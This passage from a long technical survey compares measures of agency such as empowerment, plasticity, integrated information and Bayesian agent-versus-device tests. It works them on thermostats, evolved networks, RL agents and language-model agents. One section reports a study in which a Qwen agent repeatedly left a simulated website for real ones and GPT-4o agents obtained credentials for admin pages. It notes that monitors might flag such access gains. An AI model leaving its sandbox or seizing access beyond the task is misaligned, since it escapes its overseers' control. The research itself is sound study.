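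The same question arises for the stuck thermostat. If its contacts have melted together, "off" is not an available action, and the thermostat scores 0. If the contacts work but a faulty program always selects "on", the empty shell is intact, and the thermostat scores 0.531. The two devices behave identically, but their scores differ because the first fault counts as part of the body and the second as part of the controller. The measure includes no rule for separating the body from the controller.

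The other mistake is to label an outside schedule as an action. In Tsiokos's example, a bit that follows an external schedule determines what happens next, and the agent's actions have no effect. A researcher who treats the schedule as the agent's choice finds 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct value is 0. Similarly, if someone counts the wind's direction as the weather vane's action and the vane's next position as the reading, the capacity is 1 bit. The error doesn't show up in the calculation, because the channel from wind to vane is real. The researcher needs separate grounds for deciding which variables belong to the system, and Tsiokos says that he assumes this division rather than discovering it.

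He therefore makes empowerment only one of three conditions for an agent. First, the system must be able to persist. To check this, he looks for a set of safe states in which the system always has the resources for some action that is certain to keep it in the set. Second, the system must be stable as an object. He describes it coarsely, leaving out some internal details, and finds which coarse state it is most likely to be in after a fixed number of steps. The coarse state counts as stable if applying this prediction twice gives the same result as applying it once. Third, the system must have positive empowerment, counting only sequences of actions that it has the resources to carry out.

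His test case is a simulated system that moves around a ring, suffers damage and uses a budget to repair itself. When he removed the repair action under normal costs, no set of safe states remained, so the system had no empowerment. The evidence on stability is weaker. The share of unstable coarse states was 1 without repair and 0 with it, but the version without repair also moved right at every step, and constant movement changes the coarse state regardless of damage. In a separate comparison of seven variants, the share was 0.333 for the full system and 0 for the one without repair, the opposite of what would support his argument.

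The extra conditions don't exclude the stuck thermostat while keeping the working one. If a hot room is the only safe state, neither device can persist in his sense, because he requires safety under every possible outcome and heating fails one time in ten. When the prediction covers two steps, the stability condition favours the stuck device. The stuck heater is always on, but the working heater is most likely to be in the opposite state two steps later, so applying the prediction twice returns it to its starting state. Over four steps, both count as stable.

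### What the agent could do, what it believes and what it will do

A natural response to the stuck thermostat is to measure what a system really does with its options. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish several quantities called empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of the agent's actions, while subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent believes they have. Both are potential, because they assume that the agent is free to do anything. Actual empowerment takes into account how the agent's preferences narrow its choices. A footballer can usually send the ball to many places, but one who wants to score and has an open goal in front of them has only one. True empowerment, what the agent can really do, would have to account for both false beliefs and preferences, and Wilson and colleagues don't yet have a way to calculate it.

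A small maze illustrates subjective empowerment. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can enter the left arm, enter the right arm or go to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is trapped and gets the same observation from then on, so its empowerment is 0. At first, the agent expects an even chance of cheese or shock in either arm, so it has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or going to the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After visiting the cue, it expects a different observation from each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

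Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as intermediate, low and high agency. But the cue did not change the effects of the agent's actions. Someone who knew where the cheese was could have calculated 1.585 bits from the start, because one arm would give cheese, the other would give a shock, and the third action would show the cue. The rise measures the agent's knowledge, which is reasonable to count in an agent that has to plan but is different from influence over the maze.

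The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent senses its position, the cue and the reward, which can combine in 24 ways. Every action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum on the first step. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations the agent has a preference about, which would bring something like a goal back into the measure.

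Actual empowerment does not solve the problem of the stuck thermostat either. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that always prefers cheese would always have an actual empowerment of 0, because it will do only one thing at each point. A working thermostat will also do exactly one thing at a given room temperature, so it scores 0, the same as the stuck one.

### A score, a drive and something to preserve

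Klyubin and his co-authors thought empowerment might be a drive that guides an organism's behaviour when it has no specific goal, not just a score that a researcher assigns from outside. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They set out three hypotheses: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, that evolution tends to increase it, and that it can motivate artificial agents that have no specific task. They add that no work has yet settled any of the three.

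A high score does not imply such a drive. The stuck thermostat, for example, does nothing to keep its 0.531 bits. The drive alone also does not always lead to sensible behaviour. In the maze, an agent that cared only about empowerment would have reason to avoid the cheese, because the arm containing it is a trap. Klyubin and his co-authors recommend keeping one's options open only when everything else is equal.

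Several researchers have proposed a third use of empowerment, in which a robot or an AI assistant keeps the empowerment of the humans around it high and so would not have to guess what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear connection with people's ability to attain their goals. They instead take a wide range of goals that a person might have, work out how likely the person would be to attain each one if they pursued it, and combine the results into a measure of the person's power. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they pursue has a power of log₂ k bits.

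*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) works out how this kind of power is related to empowerment. It first changes the definition of empowerment to suit a person who watches what happens and reacts. In the original definition, the agent commits to all n actions at the start, and only the final reading counts. Suppose a faulty circuit turns a lamp on or off at random at the first step, whether or not the person presses the button, but a press always switches the lamp at the second step. A person who plans both steps in advance has no control over the lamp's final state, while a person who looks before the second step can leave it on or off as they like.

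The closed-loop version captures this with directed information, which adds up what the actions so far contribute to each new reading for someone who has seen all the earlier ones:

Closed-loop empowerment = max Σ I(X₁, …, Xₜ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

The sum is over the steps t, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in response to earlier readings. For the lamp with the faulty circuit, the first step contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1 bit, while the original measure gives 0 bits for the two steps together.

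Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then prove a chain of inequalities. If a person usually attains whatever goal they pursue, an observer can usually tell from the outcome which goal it was. So high power guarantees that events carry at least a certain amount of information about the person's goal. This information can reach the world only through the person's actions, so it cannot exceed the directed information from actions to events, which in turn cannot exceed closed-loop empowerment. The guarantees do not hold in reverse, and the counterexamples are easy to verify by hand. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out the derivations and drafted the text.

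In one example, an assistant chooses between two control panels for a person who may have any of four goals. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. The second panel lets the person attain any one of the four goals at any one of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives only 13 histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first panel, even though it doesn't help the person reach any of the goals.

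Another counterexample rewires the controls so that each goal produces the outcome meant for a different one. In the room with the heater, suppose a person works the switch by hand and is equally likely to want the room hot or cold. They succeed nine times in ten, and all the quantities in the chain are 0.531 bits. If somebody secretly replaces the heater with a cooler, the person gets the wrong temperature nine times in ten. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer what the person wanted, and the switch still affects the room as strongly as before, so revelation and empowerment remain at 0.531 bits. Only the amount that the person's power guarantees falls, to 0.

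This is the change that separates the fixed thermostat from the re-tuning one, yet empowerment is the same for both, before and after.

Such cases are extreme, but the measures also disagree in ordinary ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 one-step situations and no useless switches or rewired controls. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments. People can also compete for influence. In a preprint cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant that raised one person's empowerment lowered a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of generated environments. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by combining the power of everyone affected and giving the most weight to those with the least power.

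### Plasticity, or influence in the other direction

None of these refinements addresses the simplest complaint about the stuck thermostat, that it does not respond to the room. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) addresses this with a measure of plasticity, which it defines as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. The measure is a generalised form of directed information, and reversing its direction gives empowerment.

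In a simple version of the idea for the one-bit systems, the environment's state is the input to a channel and the system's next state is the output. The channel can also run from the system to the environment, and in both directions the present state of the other variables is known.

| System | Capacity from system to environment | Capacity from environment to system |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 |
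| Clock with a dial that copies it | 1 | 0 |
| Weather vane | 0 | 1 |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 |
| Thermostat, either kind | 0.531 | 1 |
| Thermostat stuck on | 0.531 | 0 |

Only the working thermostats score above 0 in both columns. The stuck thermostat and the clock with the dial are excluded because nothing in the room affects them, and the vane and the toggle are excluded because they react but have no effect. Requiring influence in both directions therefore gives a more plausible result than requiring any single capacity, though it still admits the two units that only copy each other, which score 1 bit in both columns.

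Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment are in tension. This is because the information flows in the two directions add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed the entropy of either record. An agent with one bit of action per step can use it to respond to what it has observed or to do something that its observations did not determine, but it cannot fully do both with the same bit. The capacities in the table can add up to more than 1 bit because each comes from a separate experiment in which someone sets one side freely.

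A thermostat that follows the room exactly is at one end of this trade-off, because all the information in its actions comes from the temperatures it has measured. A heater that switches on and off at random is at the other end. It has as much influence on the room as it can have, but its actions don't depend on the temperature.

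## What happens when the measures are run on evolved and trained agents?

Networks that evolve or learn follow rules that nobody wrote, unlike a thermostat, whose rule anyone can read from its description. Researchers often know how well such a network performs without knowing how it works. To compare autonomy measures, Albantakis collected 97 small networks that solve the same kind of navigation task but are built differently. A measure reflects the task if networks that solve the same version of it get nearly the same score, and reflects how each network is built if their scores differ widely.

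### Ninety-seven networks on a marked path

The networks steer simulated agents along a path where symbols mark the left and right turns. An agent gains a point for every location it visits on the path and loses a quarter of a point for every step off it. If it reaches the goal early, the remaining time is added to its score. Each network has four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units, all binary. Mutation and selection shape both the connections and the rule each unit follows.

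Albantakis used three versions of the task. In the first, one symbol always means left and the other always means right, so an agent only needs to react to what it senses. In the second, the two symbols have random meanings in each trial, so the agent has to find out which is which and remember it. The third has four symbols with random meanings. She ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one network from the last generation of each run. All 50 networks from the first version completed every path, as did 31 of 50 from the second and 16 of 50 from the third. These 97 networks also completed two paths on which they had not evolved.

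The successful networks averaged 1.9 working hidden units in the version with fixed symbols and 3.4 in the other two. All three versions produced some networks whose hidden units influence one another in a loop and others whose signals run in only one direction, apart from individual units that feed back to themselves.

Three of the measures she compared need some explanation. Effective information, the version of self-prediction that sets all n states of a system equally often, is an average over those states:

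EI = (1/n) Σ D(v)

D(v) measures how much the distribution of states that follow v differs from the overall distribution of next states. The D in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does the same for actions. If that algorithm starts with all actions equally likely, its first estimate of the channel's capacity equals the channel's effective information.

Integrated information, written Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. In simplified terms, a researcher divides a system in every possible way and calculates how much each division changes what the present state implies about the previous and next states. Φ is the smallest of these changes. Two unrelated clocks have a Φ of 0 because separating them changes nothing, so Φ can test whether parts belong together, which self-prediction cannot. Φ is also 0 for any system in which signals run in only one direction, because the first units receive nothing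 from the rest.

Albantakis used the measure of causal strength to identify the actual causes of each motor state and to calculate what share of them lies in the hidden units rather than the sensors.

| Measure | What it computes | What the scores depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-motor information | What the sensors tell about the motors one step later | Task: lowest with two changing symbols |
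| Self-prediction, A* | What the network's state tells about its next state | Task and wiring |
| Conditional autonomy, A₄ | The same, for an observer who knows the last four sensor states | Task |
| Transfer entropy from the sensors | What the sensors add to the network's own state | Little difference between tasks |
| Non-trivial closure, A* − A₄ | How far the network models its environment | Little difference between tasks |
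| Effective information | Self-prediction with all states set equally often | Task, with wide differences between networks |
| Integrated information, Φ | What the weakest division would destroy | Wiring |
| Causal strength | The hidden units' share in causing actions | The individual network |

### What the scores reflect

Conditional autonomy was close to 0 for the networks with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for the others, with very little variation within each group. Albantakis interprets this bit as the agent's memory of what the symbols mean in the current trial. Networks in the four-symbol version might have scored higher than those in the two-symbol version if they had used both of the sensors that read the symbols, but none of the successful ones did.

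The bit also depends on Albantakis's use of sensors to stand in for the environment. A symbol's meaning in a given trial is a fact about the environment, so an observer who knew the environment's full state would know the meaning too, and the agent's memory would add nothing. The memory counts as autonomous only because the observer sees just the last four sensor states, which may not include the moment when the agent learned the meaning. Albantakis expects that the score might fall to 0 with a longer history, as it did for the vane with a logbook.

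Self-prediction (A*) differed between all three versions, and in each version the networks with loops scored highest. But A* correlated at 0.99 with the network's entropy, which Albantakis attributes to the networks being deterministic, so for these networks it measures little more than how varied their states are. It correlated at 0.85 with conditional autonomy.

The correlation between the observed and interventional versions of conditional autonomy was only 0.70. Networks that solved the same version of the task had nearly the same observed score, but their interventional scores varied widely and were generally higher. The interventional version sets every state equally often, which reveals responses that never occur while a network follows a path. For example, four hidden units have 16 possible states. If a network uses only two of them, the units' self-prediction cannot exceed 1 bit,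 while their effective information can reach 4 bits. Across the 97 networks, the correlation between self-prediction and effective information was 0.78.

Albantakis found a sharper disagreement when she measured how hard a network's activity is to compress. For activity recorded during the task, complexity was lowest in the networks with two changing symbols. When she put the networks into every possible state and held their sensors fixed, the order of the three versions reversed, and these networks scored highest. She concludes that they could behave in more complex ways than the task requires. But evolution selects only for what a network does in states that occur, so the network's responses in other states may be accidents of its history. It is debatable whether those responses should count towards its autonomy.

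Φ was related to how the networks were wired, partly because it is 0 by definition for any network without a loop between units. A related score, the summed integrated information of all the mechanisms in a network, had a correlation of 0.80 with the size of the largest group of units connected in loops. The hidden units' share in causing actions was not correlated with any of the other autonomy measures. One network had a low share with an intermediate Φ. Another had a high share with a Φ of 0, so an agent's actions can come mostly from its internal state even when that state does not form an integrated whole.

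Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This makes sense if autonomy depends on mechanism. Over any fixed number of steps, a network with loops can be replaced by a larger one without loops that gives the same responses but has a Φ of 0. Anyone who thinks agency is a matter of behaviour would therefore have to reject Φ as a measure of it.

### Information that isn't there

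Albantakis could calculate the interventional scores exactly because she had a complete table of each network's transitions. For most systems, researchers have only a record of behaviour. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, counts how often each combination of states occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. This tends to give too high a value, because unrelated variables usually look slightly related in a finite sample. For example, if two fair coins are each tossed twice, there is a one in four chance that both give a different result on the second toss. The plug-in estimate is then 1 bit, indicating a perfect relationship, even though the coins are unrelated.

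If X and Y are unrelated once Z is known, the average error in estimating I(X; Y | Z) from N samples is approximately

|Z| (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where |X| is the number of values that X can take. For three one-bit variables and a thousand samples, the error is 0.0014 bits, which is negligible. For three one-byte variables, each with 256 values, the formula gives 12 bits even with a million samples.

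One byte can carry only 8 bits, so neither the true value nor the estimate can be as high as 12. The approximation fails because a million samples are spread over almost 17 million possible combinations. For three unrelated bytes with all values equally likely, a direct calculation gives an expected plug-in estimate of about 4 bits when the true value is 0, so an estimate from a sample this small is useless. A researcher would need about 1.2 billion samples to bring the error down to 0.01 bits. One byte each is also very little for describing a system, its environment and its next state, and conditioning on a longer history multiplies the number of combinations again.

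### What a sample can certify

Another approach is to train a neural network to recognise pairs that belong together. In a method called InfoNCE, the network receives one value x and K candidates for y, of which only one really occurred with x. It gives each candidate a score f, and the estimate is the average of

log₂ [ 2^f(x, y) / ( (1/K) Σ 2^f(x, yⱼ) ) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates. On average this cannot exceed the true mutual information, so researchers call it a variational lower bound and train the network to make it as high as possible. But the sum includes the true partner, so even a network that always recognises it scores no more than log₂ K. With 256 candidates, the estimate cannot go above 8 bits, however much information there is.

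Other methods have a similar limit. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that any lower bound that makes no assumptions about the probabilities and holds with high confidence cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

For example, suppose a thousand sheets of paper each carry a long random code and a copy of it. The information that a code gives about its copy equals the code's length, say 500 bits. But if someone had drawn the codes from a list of only ten million, a thousand sheets would still contain no repeats 95 per cent of the time, and the record would look the same. To be right in both cases, one can claim no more than the base-2 logarithm of ten million, about 23 bits.

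The theorem gives a stricter limit. As stated in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), if a bound computed from N samples holds with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ it is no higher than log N. So the bound can certify at most about 10 bits with a thousand samples and about 20 with a million, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed.

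The limit hardly matters for a thermostat, but it does for the exoplanet visitors, who are looking for systems that carry forward nearly as much information as they can hold. Anything as complex as a cell could carry forward far more than 20 bits, and the visitors could not confirm that from a million readings without assumptions about how the system works. Seth's regression avoids the limit by assuming that the relationships are linear.

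### Autonomy during learning

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) tracks the scores during reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. It examines whether the agent becomes more autonomous as it learns, which the total reward cannot show.

Ingel and colleagues' first agent moved on a 5 × 5 grid, where food appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. The agent had no memory, so they defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. They had tried using its location instead, but the results were hard to interpret. They knew all the transition probabilities in this case, so they could calculate the scores without sampling.

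Both autonomy scores rose for much of the training and fell towards the end, while the information shared by agent and environment increased. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the best policy leaves an agent less freedom than a mediocre one. When food rarely disappeared, the best policy was always to go after it, and the information unique to the agent dropped to 0. They think this information may be the better measure of autonomy when the environment drives the agent, but the most successful agent scored lowest on it, as would an animal that always goes straight to visible food.

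The second task required memory. An agent had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1, but the environment hid the current symbol with probability h. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 networks for each of 11 values of h between 0 and 1, and treated the state of a 32-unit memory as the system. An agent that always answers 1 is right two-thirds of the time. One network trained with h = 0.9 started at about that level and came close to a perfect score. As it improved, the information shared by its memory and the environment rose. Like the tide clock, the trained network keeps time with a pattern that is usually hidden from it.

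At the end of training, conditional autonomy made up a small part of the total information about the memory's next state when h was 0.5 or less, and most of it when h was higher. Ingel and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are more autonomous when they have to rely on memory. However, the absolute amount of conditional autonomy fell as h increased, and its share grew only because the total fell even more.

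The estimates also come from small samples. For each measurement, Ingel and colleagues ran the agent for 600 steps, sorted the memory's values into 15 bins and counted. With 15 memory states and six environment states, the bias formula gives an error of 1.4 bits for conditional autonomy but only 0.24 bits for self-prediction. These figures assume that successive memory states are unrelated, which they aren't in a trained network, so the real errors are probably smaller. But the errors may change as the memory occupies more bins, which could look like a change in autonomy.

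The environment's state includes the current position in the sequence, so if a network's memory held only that position, it would add nothing for someone who knew the environment, and conditional autonomy would be 0. The large share at high h must therefore come from something else, such as traces of earlier symbols or the error in counting, which is a further reason for caution.

Ingel and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict behaviour under new conditions. In one test, they replaced one visible symbol in five with a wrong one. The information unique to an agent's memory, measured under the original conditions, correlated more strongly with its success in this test at higher values of h. This is expected if the measure captures reliance on memory, because an agent that relies on memory can ignore a misleading symbol. In another test, they changed the sequence to 2, 2, 2, and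 the scores predicted nothing interesting. Most agents copied the new symbols when they could see them and went back to the old sequence when they could not.

### Agents that act through language

Counting states and actions doesn't work when the states are web pages and the actions are sentences. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead used InfoNCE to measure how much language model agents influence what happens next. They wanted to evaluate agents without writing a separate test for every goal.

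Song and colleagues measure effective empowerment, the information an agent's action gives about a later state, given the present state. They use the actions the agent takes, not the mix of actions that would maximize this information. Like actual empowerment, the measure is therefore 0 for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, however skilled it is. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals, so that an agent may act differently when it returns to the same state. The estimator never receives the goals, but the score still depends on which goals the researchers chose.

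The argument for a link between empowerment and ability uses a theorem adapted from earlier work. Under this theorem, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if rewards are spread evenly over all states, the agent can reach every state, and the agent is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher reward. The last assumption already gives the agent some competence.

Song and colleagues estimate the score by converting the text into short lists of numbers and training two InfoNCE scores together, one that includes the action and one that does not, then subtracting the second from the first. Each comes from a lower bound, but their difference can be higher or lower than the true value. In two text games where they could compute the true value, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94.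 When they described the same states in varied wording, counting gave typical errors of 0.302 and 0.438 bits because it treated every new phrase as a new state. Their method had errors of 0.048 and 0.127 bits.

In the games, empowerment generally rose and fell with performance. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Giving the agent a memory of its last three steps raised effective empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

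The results were less consistent on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. Empowerment had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward on three of the sites but no clear relationship with it on the shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there were difficult for the reasoning about prices they required, not the navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures such as how varied the visited pages were.

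The choice of reward also matters, because Song and colleagues rewarded success less when it took more steps. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17.1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-4o 14.2 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 4.7 per cent. But o3 had the lowest empowerment of the three, at 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

Some high scores came from influence that had nothing to do with the task. In 43 of its 106 attempts on the Reddit copy, Qwen left the simulated site for real websites. The wide variety of pages it reached raised its score but didn't help with the task. On a customer-service test for airlines, larger Qwen models had both higher empowerment and higher rewards. On the retail version, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models called tools that did not exist and received a variety of error messages,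 which counted as influence over later states. The bit count includes such error messages along with useful results, just as it included the seven useless switches in the example of the two control panels.

In a final experiment, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112 bits. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 22 invalid entries. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use such jumps in score to notice when an agent gains access to new resources. However, the estimates are imprecise. The true average of this information can't be below 0, so the score for invalid passwords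 is off by at least 0.112 bits, while the difference between valid and invalid passwords is only 0.266 bits.

### Predicting with and without the action

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, measures influence through prediction errors and so does not need to estimate probabilities. The system is a small recurrent network that receives four wave-like signals and can add to one of them by acting. One predictor receives the network's internal state and its action, and a second receives only the internal state. Agency gain is the difference between their errors:

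Agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Agency gain resembles Seth's G-autonomy, with the system's action in place of its past. Ye treats it as an approximation of the conditional mutual information between the action and the next observation. For Gaussian variables, though, that information depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction errors with and without the action. Agency gain is the difference between those errors, so it changes with the units of the signal. Ye also reports the gain as a share of the error without the action, but this share still depends on the size of the actions relative to the signal.

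When a trained network chose its own actions, knowing the action removed 80.7 per cent of the prediction error. With random actions, it removed 98.8 per cent. The second predictor, which is not given the action, cannot guess a random one, so unpredictable actions raise the gain, just as they raised outgoing transfer entropy for the machine that tosses a coin.

Ye therefore adds a second test, in which the predictor receives a zero instead of the real action while the action still affects the signal. With the trained network, the predictor's error rose to 17.32 times its normal value. At the end of the random-action phase, when the network was still untrained, the error was 0.95 times normal. Ye explains that the untrained network produced actions close to zero during this test, so replacing them with zero changed little, even though the predictor had already learned to use the action. The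 test shows whether a predictor relies on information about large actions, which is only indirect evidence that a system controls what it observes.

Agency gain also worked badly as a training objective. When Ye trained the network directly to increase it, the network settled on an almost constant action, and the share of error removed averaged −4.9 per cent, with wide variation between runs. A constant action can have a large effect on the signal, but the second predictor soon learns to account for it. The other test, which replaces the action with zero, gave misleadingly high results. It multiplied the error by about 141 in a related training method that also produced a constant action.

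The network did better when it considered four possible actions at each step and chose the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. This removed 84.1 per cent of the error on average over five runs with different random starting values. Ye made the same comparison for all three ways of choosing actions, after fixing bugs in an earlier version of the two that failed. Most of the other results come from a single run.

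Ye also examined whether the network keeps a record of its actions. After a period of action ended, a simple readout of the network's internal state detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments when the network had recently acted. When Ye added an input that tracked the size of recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5 per cent. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the added input is a fading record of those actions. Agency gain barely changed, with an error reduction of 81.1 per cent without the added input and 80.7 per cent with it. A network can therefore have a high agency gain even when its state contains little readable trace of its recent actions.

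## How does a Bayesian test judge the same systems?

The measures so far can all be computed without knowing what a system is trying to achieve. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two hypotheses about a system's behaviour, one that it pursues a goal and the other that it follows a rule from inputs to outputs. An observer watches the system, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis.

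The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished the physical stance, in which people predict a thing's behaviour from its makeup and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, in which they predict it by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics is the better choice there. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is four words long. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

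### Averaging over rules and goals

The observer starts with a set of possible devices, each with a prior weight w, and averages the probabilities that they give to the outputs seen so far. The observer does the same for a set of possible goals:

M(device) = Σ w(d) · P(outputs | inputs, d)

M(agent) = Σ w(u) · P(outputs | inputs, u)

Here d runs over the devices and u over the goals. The two classes start out equally probable, so the probability that the system is an agent is

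P(agent | record) = M(agent) / ( M(agent) + M(device) )

Averaging lowers a class's score when some of its hypotheses don't fit the record. If a class contains a thousand equally weighted deterministic rules and only one fits, the average is 1/1000, even though that rule fits perfectly.

To turn a goal into probabilities, the observer needs a model of the environment and must work out which actions serve the goal best. Because real agents make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent chooses one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of ε. Ten good choices out of ten then contribute a factor of 1/11, while eight out of ten contribute 1/495. The observer also divides by the number of equally good actions at each good choice and by the number of bad ones at each mistake.

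### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four agent hypotheses gave the triangle the goal of reaching a different balloon. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The devices could also make errors. In a new context, the device average gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the same move follows every time, its probability rises to 2/5 the second time the context occurs and 1/2 the third time.

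The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation. The difference between the two numbers determines the odds.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
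| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the wall-follower, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues report gives odds of only about 30 million to 1. These odds don't match their own likelihoods, but the conclusion is the same.

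The roundabout route to the blue balloon gets higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one, but not because it is more rational. It is longer, so it provides more evidence, and a simple reactive rule has trouble producing it. For the random walk, a fair four-sided die would score 138.63 and beat both classes. The test has no option for "neither", so the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the devices fit the noise slightly less badly than the agents.

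In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. Under the assumption that agents keep one goal throughout, the device explanation scored 64.49 and the agent explanation 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. This change improved the agent score to 30.30 and reversed the result, favouring the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one.

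The grid tests whether the calculation behaves sensibly, but the experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, so there was no independent fact about whether it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the results with human judgements. People might disagree about the wall-follower, for example, because "it wants to avoid walls" is a natural description of it, and that goal was not among the four.

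### The one-bit systems

A smaller version of the test, invented here only for illustration, can be worked out by hand for the one-bit systems. The devices are the 16 deterministic rules that give S' for each combination of S and E. Each agent has one of four goals for the temperature after its next action takes effect, given the present temperature: "always hot", "always cold", "stay the same" or "change". An agent knows how the room responds and always chooses the action more likely to produce the temperature it wants. If both actions are equally good, it tosses a coin. For the other systems, the goals apply in the same way to the wind, the button or the coin. Each class has a total weight of 1/2, divided equally among its members.

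A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot, which fits the goal "change". Once all four combinations of S and E have occurred, one device in 16 and one goal in four still fit:

| System | Device average | Agent average | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, weather vane or toggle, after ten steps | 1/16 | 1/1,024 | 64 to 1 for device |
| Thermostat, either kind | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4 to 1 for agent |
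| Thermostat stuck on | 1/4 | 1/4 | even |

The clock, the vane and the toggle cannot affect their environments. Under any goal, each of their actions is therefore as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the probability of guessing ten in a row is 1/2¹⁰. The odds for "device" double with every further step. They are also higher if some combination of S and E has not occurred yet, because more device rules then still fit the observations. This is likely when the wind is steady.

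While the heater is in place, the odds for both thermostats stay at 4 to 1 however long the observer watches, because both surviving explanations predict every later step perfectly. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler during the record, and the observer knew about it, no device rule would fit the re-tuning thermostat both before and after the swap, but the goal "change" would fit throughout. The fixed thermostat would still fit its device rule but no constant goal. The Bayesian test can therefore separate the two if a swap occurs, whereas the mechanism test examines the effect of a swap directly.

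The stuck thermostat, which has the same empowerment as a working one, gets even odds between "agent" and "device" because its heater is never off in the record, and four device rules make the same predictions while the heater is on. If someone switched the heater off by hand at both temperatures and it came back on each time, only one of those rules would still fit the record. The odds would then rise to 4 to 1 for "agent", since an agent with the goal "always hot" would always have the heater on.

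### Where the verdict comes from

These odds depend on which rules and goals the observer considers, even when the thermostat stays the same. If devices may read only E, there are four possible devices instead of 16, and the fixed thermostat's odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1. If devices may read the heater's previous state as well as the original inputs, there are 256, and the odds rise to 64:1 for "agent" after all eight input combinations have occurred.

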